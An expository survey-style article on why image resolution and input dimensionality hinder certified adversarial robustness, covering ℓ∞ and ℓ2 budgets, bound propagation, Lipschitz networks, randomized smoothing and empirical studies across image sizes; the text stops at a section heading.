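# Input dimensionality and image resolution as obstacles to certified training

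## Perturbation budgets, certificates and image size

Certified training methods build image classifiers with a proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the predicted class. Researchers want such proofs because ordinary neural networks, even accurate ones, tend to misclassify images whose pixels have been deliberately changed, often too slightly for a person to notice. These images are called adversarial examples. The most successful practical remedy, adversarial training, generates them during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. This makes networks much harder to fool, but a stronger attack might still succeed. A certificate proves that no attack can succeed on a particular image if the change stays below a particular size.

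The proofs work best on small images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, where its method certified 64.4% of test images against changes of up to two grey levels in every colour value. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64×64, the same method certified 14.1%, even though the changes were limited to one grey level. Image size cannot account for the whole drop, since telling 1,000 classes apart is harder than telling ten apart at any size. Estimating how much it does account for requires a careful definition of a "small change", because the usual ways of measuring one behave differently as images grow.

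### Images, norms and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, where d is height times width times the number of colour channels. A 28×28 grey image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has d = 784. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, and a 224×224 colour image, the usual input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528. Doubling the height and width quadruples d. By convention each value runs from 0 to 1, but image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, which is why papers in this field use fractions such as 2/255, equal to two grey levels.

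A perturbation δ is a list of d changes, one for each value. Two norms dominate as measures of its size:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the size of its largest single change, while the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, which depends on all the changes. Changing one value by 0.5 gives a size of 0.5 in both norms. Changing a hundred values by 0.05 each also gives an ℓ2 size of 0.5, but an ℓ∞ size of only 0.05. The budget, ε, is the largest size the attacker may use in the stated norm, and the ball of radius ε is the set of all perturbations within that budget. In the ℓ∞ norm, this ball is a box because each value can change by up to ε independently of the others.

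### Certificates and how to score them

A classifier is robust at an image if its prediction stays the same throughout the ball. The image's true robust radius is the distance to the nearest image with a different prediction, which is usually infeasible to compute for a large network. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training stable networks, distinguishes this radius from the certified radius, which is a proven lower bound on it. A certified radius of 0.3 means that no perturbation smaller than 0.3 changes the prediction, but the smallest one that does may have size 0.31 or 3.

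Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* that a prediction can be certified as stable even when it is wrong. Certified accuracy, the usual score, is therefore the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, the share of images that stay correctly classified under every perturbation within radius ε. Testing with attacks gives only an upper bound, because an image that survives every attack tried may still be misclassified under another perturbation. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten eight that survived a strong attack of 200 steps with ten random restarts, but exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network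 classify it as a two.

Brau and colleagues also stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A heavily trained network may be very hard to fool, with no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because the distance to its decision boundary has a simple formula, but that distance may be tiny. Certified training has to achieve both, and three families of methods attempt this.

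Bound propagation computes ranges that contain every value an attacker could produce. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each input value lies between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the version that needs the least computation, calculates a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the output score for each class. If the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limit for every other class, no allowed input can change the answer. Gowal and colleagues found that IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, little enough to repeat at every training step, and they trained networks partly on the worst-case scores these limits give. However, the ranges ignore how neurons vary together, so they include outputs that no allowed input produces, and IBP can fail to certify a network that is robust. Complete verifiers can resolve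 these failures by splitting the problem into ever smaller cases, but as De Palma notes, their worst-case running time is exponential in the size of the network.

Lipschitz networks limit how much the scores can change when the input changes. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest possible change in the output per unit change in the input. If an attacker moves the input by an ℓ2 distance r, the vector of scores moves by at most L·r, and the top score's lead over any other score shrinks by at most √2·L·r. The prediction is therefore safe as long as r is below lead/(√2·L), which can be computed with a single forward pass. Designers bound L by building the network from layers that each have a constant of at most 1, because the network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Without such a bound, a small change to the input can erase a large lead. On one CIFAR-10 image that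 Brau and colleagues plotted, an ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 and lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one, called the base classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, label each copy with the base classifier, and return the majority label. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. They proved that the label stays the same within an ℓ2 radius that grows with the noise level and with the majority label's share of the vote. The base classifier can be any network, and at the time smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.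 The guarantee is probabilistic, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate per image in their experiments. Certification is also slow, because they used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph.

The natural norm differs across these families. IBP starts from a box, which is exactly an ℓ∞ ball, whereas Gaussian smoothing and most Lipschitz networks produce an ℓ2 radius. Comparing them requires converting one kind of budget into the other, and the conversion factor depends on d.

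### A fixed ℓ∞ budget allows longer perturbations on larger images

Suppose every value may change by at most ε. Each squared change is then at most ε², and there are d of them, so

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √(d·ε²) = ε√d.

The attacker reaches the maximum length, ε√d, by moving every value by exactly ε, up or down. This is always possible when ε is at most 1/2, because a value between 0 and 1 then has room to move by ε in at least one direction. The best ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier whose weights are all nonzero moves every value by the full ε. A perturbation drawn at random from the box has a length of about ε√(d/3), or 58% of the maximum, so its length also grows with √d. The last three columns of the table give the maximum length at three common budgets.

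| Image | d | √d | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 28×28 grey | 784 | 28.0 | 0.110 | 0.220 | 0.878 |
| 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.217 | 0.435 | 1.74 |
| 64×64 colour | 12,288 | 110.9 | 0.435 | 0.869 | 3.48 |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 388.0 | 1.52 | 3.04 | 12.2 |

Going from 32×32 to 224×224 multiplies the number of values by 49 and the length by 7. At a budget of 8/255, standard on CIFAR-10, the length grows from 1.74 to 12.2. The table shows that 2/255 at 32×32 and 1/255 at 64×64 give the same length, 0.435. Published benchmarks happen to use both settings. De Palma tests CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255 but both 64×64 datasets at 1/255, the budget Gowal and colleagues had already chosen for 64×64 ImageNet in 2018. The weak results at 64×64 therefore come from tests with a per-value budget half the size of the smaller CIFAR-10 budget.

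The same inequality turns an ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ∞ one. A box of half-width ε fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d, so a classifier with a certified ℓ2 radius of r is also safe against every ℓ∞ perturbation up to r/√d. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used this on CIFAR-10 in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Their smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 68.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, and hence at least 68.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. That beat the methods designed for the ℓ∞ norm at the time, including IBP at 50.0%. The ℓ2 certificate also covers many perturbations that the ℓ∞ budget rules out, such as changing a single value by 111 grey levels when the budget allows two. This was workable at 32×32, but at 224×224 the same ℓ∞ budget requires an ℓ2 radius of 3.04.

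The table gives the radius that an ℓ2 method must reach to cover a given ℓ∞ budget. This radius rises in proportion to the height of the image, but that doesn't prove that large images are harder to defend, because distances between images grow too. Replacing every pixel in two pictures with a k×k block of identical pixels multiplies both the ℓ2 distance between the pictures and ε√d by k, so the attacker gains nothing relative to that distance.

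### A fixed ℓ2 budget allows fainter ones

A fixed ℓ2 budget has the opposite effect, allowing a smaller average change per value as images get larger. An attacker with budget r who changes all d values equally changes each by r/√d, which is the largest average change the budget allows. The customary budget for Lipschitz networks is 36/255, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, call widely used and apply unchanged to CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet (64×64) and ImageNet. It allows an average change of about 0.65 grey levels per value at 32×32, 0.32 at 64×64 and 0.09 at 224×224.

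Ordinary image files can't store fractions of a grey level, so it may help to count in whole levels. Since 36² = 1,296, an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change 1,296 values by one grey level each. That is 42% of the values in a 32×32 colour image but less than 1% of those in a 224×224 one, so the same budget constrains the attacker far more on the larger image.

The figure has a slightly accidental history. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, wanted an ℓ2 test comparable to an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. They looked for the ℓ2 ball with roughly the same volume as the ℓ∞ box, using the approximation

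ε₂ = √(d/π)·ε∞,

and arrived at 36/255. The formula gives 36 if d is 1,024, the number of pixels. With all 3,072 colour values it gives about 62.5/255, so the customary budget seems to be smaller than the volume argument supports even at the size for which they chose it. More to the point, the formula contains √d. Anyone who applied it afresh at 224×224, again counting pixels, would get 253/255, or very nearly 1.

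Hu and colleagues describe an ℓ2 radius of 1 as the usual budget for randomized smoothing, and they report ImageNet results at both 1 and 36/255. According to Cohen and colleagues, a perturbation of radius 1 could change one pixel by 255 levels, ten by 80, or 1,000 by 8. Spread evenly over all the values of a 224×224 photograph, it changes each by 0.66 of a grey level, almost exactly what 36/255 allows at 32×32. The ImageNet test at radius 1 is therefore the counterpart of the familiar CIFAR-10 test, while the ImageNet test at 36/255 allows about a seventh as much change per value. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that certifying a fixed ℓ2 radius is "less impressive" at 224×224 than at 56×56.

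Some researchers raise the ℓ2 budget for larger images. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which tests a defence against attacks without certifying it, uses a budget of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. At the usual image sizes, these come to about 4.6 and 3.3 grey levels per value; keeping the average change constant would require a sevenfold increase in the budget. The effect of a fixed budget depends on resolution whichever norm is used. As images get larger, a fixed ℓ∞ budget allows perturbations with a larger ℓ2 norm, while a fixed ℓ2 budget allows less change per value on average.

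### What "high dimension makes certification hard" can mean

The claim that larger images are harder to certify can mean three things. It can mean that trained classifiers are less robust on large images, so harmful perturbations exist within the budget. It can mean that proof methods become looser, so they cannot prove that a stable classifier is stable. Or it can mean that no classifier could be robust at that budget.

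Fragility, looseness and impossibility call for different evidence. A successful attack demonstrates fragility, which better training or more data might fix. Looseness shows up as images that no attack breaks and no proof covers, and fixing it requires a tighter bound. Impossibility has to come from the images and labels themselves. If two images with different labels are at most 2ε apart, the image halfway between them is within the budget of both, so no classifier can be right throughout both balls. Wong and colleagues made a similar check for MNIST and found that any two digits in the dataset are at least 3.24 apart in the ℓ2 norm, just over twice their budget of 1.58. The dataset therefore does not rule out a perfectly robust classifier at that budget, although a finite dataset cannot settle the question for every digit anyone might write.

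A little bookkeeping keeps the claims apart. Let C be a classifier's certified accuracy, R its true robust accuracy and R* the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could reach at the same budget. Then

1 − C = (1 − R*) + (R* − R) + (R − C),

and no term is negative. The term 1 − R* is the part that is impossible in principle. R* − R is what this particular classifier loses through fragility and through ordinary mistakes on unperturbed images. R − C is the looseness of the proof. Only C comes directly out of an experiment. Attacks put a ceiling on R, and R* is generally unknown.

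De Palma's certifiably trained networks score only slightly higher under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, than under formal proof: 70.6% against 64.4% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 18.4% against 14.1% on 64×64 ImageNet. R lies between the two figures, so R − C is at most about six points on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. At first sight, this suggests that looseness hardly matters and that nearly all of the shortfall comes from the classifier or the task.

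De Palma's comparison with adversarially trained networks of the same architecture shows why that reading is too quick. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the adversarially trained network classified 88.2% of clean images correctly and 73.3% under attack, but the verifier, with up to ten minutes per image, could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images it tried. The certifiably trained network reached 81.6% on clean images, 70.7% under attack and 64.4% certified. On 64×64 ImageNet, the adversarially trained network reached 40.3% on clean images, 25.3% under attack and 0% certified, while the certifiably trained network reached 28.2%, 17.9% and 5.6% (on the same kind of 500-image sample, which here gives a much lower figure than the full test). Certified training makes networks easier for the proof method to verify, but it lowers their accuracy and real robustness. Much of the looseness therefore moves from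 R − C into R* − R, where it appears as a lack of robustness. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) shows the same trade-off, with higher certified accuracy than De Palma's method but generally lower accuracy on clean images.

The loss of clean accuracy between the two kinds of network does not simply follow image size either. It is about 7 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 3 on Tiny-ImageNet and 12 on 64×64 ImageNet, all with the same maximum ℓ2 perturbation length of 0.435. It is 23 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the images are smallest but the maximum length is 1.74. Four benchmarks with different classes and amounts of data cannot establish a law, but in this set the larger budget reduced clean accuracy more than the larger images did.

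## Whether larger images are easier to attack

If classifiers become more fragile as images get larger, even the tightest proof will certify fewer images. The cause could be a lower R*, the best robust accuracy any classifier could reach, or a wider gap between R* and R, the trained network's robust accuracy. Since 2018, several theorists have argued that concentration of measure, a geometric effect, makes R* low.

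### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, a hemisphere plus a strip of width 0.1 beyond its edge covers 55% of the surface. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, they leave less than one seven-millionth of the surface uncovered.

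Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this effect to images, which are points in a d-dimensional cube because each value runs from 0 to 1. Any classifier divides the cube into one region per class. Take a class whose region fills at most half of the cube. The rest of the cube then fills at least half, so almost every point lies within a short ℓ2 distance ε of it. Only points deeper than ε inside the class's region are safe from attack, and their total volume is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). To turn this volume into a probability, let U be the highest density that the class's images reach anywhere in the cube. For a random image of the class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong or that an ℓ2 attack of size ε succeeds is then at least

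1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

If the images were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and attacks of size 1 would succeed on more than 99% of them. An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 at 224×224 already allows perturbations three times as long. The formula does not contain d, but dimension still matters because the cube's diagonal has length √d, so a perturbation of fixed length becomes smaller relative to the cube as d grows.

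The formula is weak because U, the maximum density, can be enormous. A density of 1 describes images of pure noise, in which every value is independent of its neighbours. If the 224×224 images of some class avoid just the top 0.1% of each value's range, they fit into a box with volume 0.999 to the power 150,528, or about 10⁻⁶⁵, so their density must exceed 10⁶⁵ somewhere. At ε = 3.04 the factor multiplying U is about 10⁻¹⁴, which is not nearly small enough to offset this, and the formula gives a huge negative number. Real photographs fill much less of the cube than that box does.

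Against an ℓ∞ budget, the theorem is weak even for evenly spread images. The same formula applies, with ε as the largest change to any one value, and at ε = 8/255 it gives a result below zero. Shafahi and colleagues found that a better proof would not help much, because some sets hardly grow when every value may move by ε. For example, suppose the correct label depends only on whether one value is above 1/2. A classifier that reads only that value is vulnerable at 8/255 on about 6% of evenly spread images, regardless of d.

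### Duplicated pixels and localized classes

Shafahi and colleagues did not blame dimension. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a b×b block, which leaves the task unchanged. They proved that if every classifier of the original digits is open to ℓ2 attacks of size ε with some probability, then every classifier of the enlarged digits is open to attacks of size bε with the same probability. The converse also holds. The proof turns a classifier for one size of digit into a classifier for the other. A classifier for large digits can classify small ones once they are enlarged, which multiplies the length of any perturbation by b. A classifier for small digits can classify large ones once each block is averaged, which shrinks a perturbation of length bε to at most ε. Averaging also never enlarges an ℓ∞ perturbation, so the best achievable ℓ∞ robustness cannot fall with resolution.

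When Shafahi and colleagues used ordinary training, enlarged digits were far easier to attack than the originals. With adversarial training, however, the perturbation needed to fool the network roughly doubled each time the image height doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifiers. They also compared MNIST digits at 56×56 (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values). Both datasets have ten classes, yet the CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to attack with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images. The comparison cannot prove that explanation, but it does rule out the number of input values as the cause.

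*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its images in a tiny part of the space. If a classifier fails under ℓ2 attacks of size ε on at most a share δ of images, then some class has at least 1 − δ of its images inside a set of volume at most C·exp(−dε), where d is the number of input dimensions and C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. The safe images must lie at least ε inside that region, and in high dimensions the inner part of a region has very little volume. For example, a cube with sides of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions keeps only about 10⁻²⁷ of its volume after losing 0.01 from each face. Pal and colleagues call such classes concentrated, but later work calls them localized, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

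Localization alone is not enough, since two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also required the classes to be separated. Each class needs a set that holds all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then fails under attack on at most a share δ + γ of images. It essentially assigns each class all points within ε of that class's set.

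Their example uses a sphere, where Shafahi and colleagues had proved a similar theorem. One class clusters around a point P, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere. The density at P is infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates the classes robustly. In any number of dimensions, a perturbation of size 0.01 fools it on only a tenth of the clustered class.

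Both theorems are correct, because they apply to different kinds of data. Evenly spread images cannot be defended against attacks in the ℓ2 norm. A robust classifier does exist for localized, well-separated images, although Pal and colleagues give no general method for finding it. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated concentration of measure from samples of real datasets and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

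### The same photographs at four sizes

Block copying adds pixels without adding detail, whereas a real high-resolution photograph contains both. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, started from large images and shrank them to 400×400, 256×256, 128×128 and 64×64. They used three datasets:

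- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each picture.

The study combined four network architectures with four training or defence methods: ordinary training, adversarial training, and two that clean the input, by JPEG compression or by denoising. Across three datasets and four image sizes, this gave 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

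Before running any attacks, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether the classes are localized. They drew a box around all the images of a class, with its sides along the directions in which the images vary most, and wrote its volume as exp(−λd), so that e^(−λ) is the typical side length. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 to 2.91 at 96×96, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The average λ also rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. When they put these values into the formula of Shafahi and colleagues, after correcting a misprint in its exponent, it no longer guaranteed that adversarial examples exist.

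The estimates are rough. The method needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers generated at least 30,000 variants per class by flipping, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals, and they could not go beyond 96×96. More importantly, the box around the entire VegSeed dataset also shrank, with λ rising from 0.43 to 2.31. Much of the localization is therefore a property of images in general, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises. The class boxes shrank faster than the dataset's box, but this does not establish that the classes are well separated, and the researchers consider that generally intractable to test on real images.

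They then looked for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that would fool each network on each image it had classified correctly. Their main measure is the mean squared change per value at which 90% of these attacks succeed. As image size increased from 64×64 to 400×400, this measure for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and more than 20 on ResynthDB.

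The square root of the mean squared change is the typical change per value. Multiplying it by √d gives the ℓ2 length, which is easier to compare with a budget. The table shows the converted values for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, after adversarial training on VegSeed.

| Resolution | d | Mean squared change | Typical change per value, in grey levels | ℓ2 length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
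| 64×64 | 12,288 | 0.000242 | 3.97 | 1.72 |
| 128×128 | 49,152 | 0.000100 | 2.55 | 2.22 |
| 256×256 | 196,608 | 0.0000736 | 2.19 | 3.80 |
| 400×400 | 480,000 | 0.0000432 | 1.68 | 4.55 |

The change per value fell by a factor of 2.4 while the perturbation's ℓ2 length grew by a factor of 2.6. This network is therefore safer at 400×400 than at 64×64 against an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget, but more exposed to one whose budget grows with √d. If the larger photographs had been block copies of the smaller ones and the classifier had used them optimally, the length would have grown by a factor of 6.25 and the change per value would have stayed at about four grey levels.

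On ResynthDB, the loss was sometimes worse by both measures. The mean squared change fell more than 39-fold for seven of the 16 combinations of architecture and defence, enough to reduce the ℓ2 length too. For an adversarially trained MobileNet, a small convolutional network, the length dropped from 0.93 to 0.32. The researchers suggest that high dimension does the most damage when classification relies on weak cues. The traces that distinguish one image generator from another are probably weak cues, and shrinking a picture to 64×64 may erase the faintest of them, forcing the network to use stronger ones.

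The study has several limits as evidence about certified training. All its attacks used the ℓ2 norm. The smallest typical change that fools the network is only a lower bound on the largest change in a successful ℓ∞ attack, so the falling figures are compatible with a loss of ℓ∞ robustness but do not demonstrate one. The adversarial training was also unusual, because it stopped each attack as soon as the network made a mistake instead of requiring robustness throughout a fixed budget. The measure also excludes images the network misclassifies without an attack. Higher-resolution networks usually had better clean accuracy, so they could still classify more images correctly under very small perturbations.

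One of the four architectures gives reason to doubt that the number of inputs is the cause. It uses CLIP, a network pre-trained on images with captions, and resizes every picture to 224×224. The CLIP encoder therefore received the same number of values at every resolution, yet with ordinary training on VegSeed, the mean squared change still fell tenfold as resolution increased. The finer content of the larger pictures, or the resizing itself, must have contributed.

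Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, which have to produce a particular wrong class. On VegSeed, these needed on average 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted attacks at 64×64, but only 2.3 times at 400×400. The researchers leave open whether geometry, the images or the networks caused the overall trend.

### Why gradients grow with the number of inputs

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) made a strong case that the standard way of setting up a network makes it more fragile as the number of input values, d, grows, whatever the images look like. Their argument concerns the gradient of the loss, which is the error score that training is meant to reduce. The gradient is a list of d numbers, g₁ to g_d, that describe how fast the loss changes with each input value.

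1. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d.
2. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. All the terms then add up, and the loss rises by about ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|).
3. Take a single neuron connected to all d inputs, and treat its output as the loss. Its gradient is its list of weights. Programmers usually start training from random weights with a variance of 1/d, so that the size of the output does not depend on the number of inputs. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d.
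4. Adding d terms of size 1/√d gives √d, so the attack changes the output by about ε√d.

With normally distributed weights and a budget of 2/255, the attacker can change the neuron's output by about 0.35 at 32×32 and 2.4 at 224×224. Randomly moving each input value up or down by 2/255 typically changes the output by only 0.008 at either size, because most of the changes cancel out.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same growth for deep networks built from fully connected and convolutional layers, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof assumes independent random weights of the usual size and neurons that are switched off half the time, which is a good description of a network before training. The growth appears when the budget is fixed per value. The Euclidean length of the gradient does not grow with d, so a fixed ℓ2 budget gives the attacker no extra power on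 a larger image. By this rule, the ℓ2 length needed to fool ResNet-50 on VegSeed should have stayed constant between 64×64 and 400×400 if the network's leads had not changed. It grew 2.6-fold, which is better than the rule for untrained networks predicts but well short of the 6.25-fold growth that pixel duplication permits.

Training changes the weights, so the researchers tested whether the growth persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64×64, 128×128 and 256×256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size. With little or no adversarial training, the sum of the absolute gradients grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Copying pixels cannot lower the best achievable ℓ∞ robustness, so this extra vulnerability comes entirely from the networks and is included in the term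 R* − R.

Stronger adversarial training reduced the growth in vulnerability with image size and eventually removed it. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then nearly the same at every size, as if the networks had learned to shrink the images back to 32×32. Clean accuracy began to fall at about the point where the dependence on size disappeared. The attacks were tiny, at 0.08% of the pixel range or a fifth of a grey level, so the result may not hold for a budget of 8/255.

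The growth of the gradients with image size was also a failure to generalize. As training went on, the gradients on training images became independent of size, even without adversarial training, but those on test images still grew with √d, where d is the input dimension. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks return to something like their untrained behaviour away from the training images.

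A network's architecture can make it slightly more robust. A layer that averages blocks of neurons has fixed weights of 1/n for n inputs, much smaller than the usual random weights of about 1/√n, and so reduces the gradient. In theory, if a network uses only averaging to shrink the image, its gradients do not depend on the input dimension d. In tests on CIFAR-10, averaging layers made networks more robust than the alternatives, but by less than the theory predicted.

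### How much of image space a network assigns to each class

If networks behave badly away from real images, it matters how much space there is away from them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how many dimensions are filled by the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise, changed it step by step until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 0.9 (0.8 on ImageNet), and repeated this to collect many samples. They then computed the participation ratio, which counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along the samples' principal directions, the ratio is

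(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

It equals 1 if the samples vary along a single line and d if they vary equally in all directions.

The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to a class filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, while real images of that class filled about 10. For an ordinary ImageNet network, they filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while real images filled about 20. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplied the number of dimensions filled by the network's classes by more than 40 but only roughly doubled the number filled by real images. Most of the images sampled from the network's classes look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential misalignment, because volume usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

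They argue that this mismatch causes adversarial examples. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, including images of other classes. In a simplified model with ellipsoidal regions in the CIFAR-10 space, the average squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region goes from few dimensions to all of them. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions with fewer dimensions, and the same trend appeared on ImageNet. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged about 250 dimensions per class. Samples from the regions looked like recognizable animals only for a few of the lowest-dimensional classes, such as one network's deer class, which had 80 dimensions.

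The correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it appears. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is d. If a network needs only a tiny change to classify noise as a cat, the changed samples stay close to the original noise and keep its high ratio. The measurement then partly reflects how easy the network is to fool. It still shows how little the training images determine about a network's behaviour in the rest of the space, which grows with every added pixel.

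### What extra detail gives back

Higher resolution also gives the classifier more detail to use. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated their experiment on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, shrinking 256×256 images instead of enlarging small ones. Vulnerability still depended on size in much the same way. But adversarial training achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the original images than on the shrunken ones, so for these networks the benefit of extra detail outweighed the protection from downsampling.

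Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found a similar benefit without retraining. They adversarially trained networks on 224×224 photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and tested them at sizes from 192×192 to 384×384. They applied the budget after resizing, so each value could change by the same amount at every test size. This made the attacker's longest perturbation, in Euclidean length, 14% longer at 256×256 than at 224×224. All eight networks they compared this way were still most robust at 256×256 or 288×288. The table gives the percentages for the largest convolutional network, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

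| Test size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 192×192 | 74.1 | 53.0 | 29.5 |
| 224×224 | 75.9 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| 256×256 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 31.0 |
| 288×288 | 77.7 | 57.2 | 29.8 |
| 320×320 | 77.2 | 56.6 | 27.9 |

Most of the gain at 4/255 comes from higher clean accuracy. Of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack, 73.9% were still classified correctly under attack at 224×224, 74.5% at 256×256 and 73.6% at 288×288. When Singh and colleagues tested ℓ2 attacks with a budget proportional to the image's height, the gains were marginal. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, losses to the attack outweighed the gain in clean accuracy at a lower resolution than at 4/255. The network had its best clean accuracy at 288×288 but was less robust there than at 224×224.

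## Why smoothing certificates against ℓ∞ attacks shrink with dimension

In randomized smoothing, the certified ℓ2 radius depends only on the noise level and the votes of the base classifier, not on the number of input values. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the certified radius shrinks as the number of input values grows. In 2020 three research groups proved, under different assumptions, that a better choice of noise does not prevent this shrinkage.

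### From noisy votes to a certified radius

Cohen and colleagues certify an image in four steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of 100 copies of the image, run the base classifier on them, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Do the same with 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first batch would bias the count towards whichever label happened to do well in it.
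3. Compute a lower confidence limit for the candidate's true share of the vote, meaning its share over infinitely many copies. The Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard formula for proportions, exceeds the true share with a probability of at most 0.1%.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate label and a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)),

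where p1 is the vote share of the winning label and p2 that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Researchers usually don't estimate p2. They assume that a single rival gets all the remaining votes, a simplification that is standard according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). Then p2 = 1 − p1, and the formula becomes

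R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p1).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label. The confidence limit is then 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63.

Even if all n noisy copies receive the same label, the certified radius R is finite, because a finite sample cannot rule out a rare copy that would receive a different one. In that case, with a permitted failure rate of α, the lower confidence limit on the label's probability is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the limit is 0.99993 and R is 3.81σ. Using a million copies would raise R only to 4.35σ and take ten times as much computation.

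A much larger radius therefore requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, accuracy on unattacked images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0.

### The worst base classifier with the same votes

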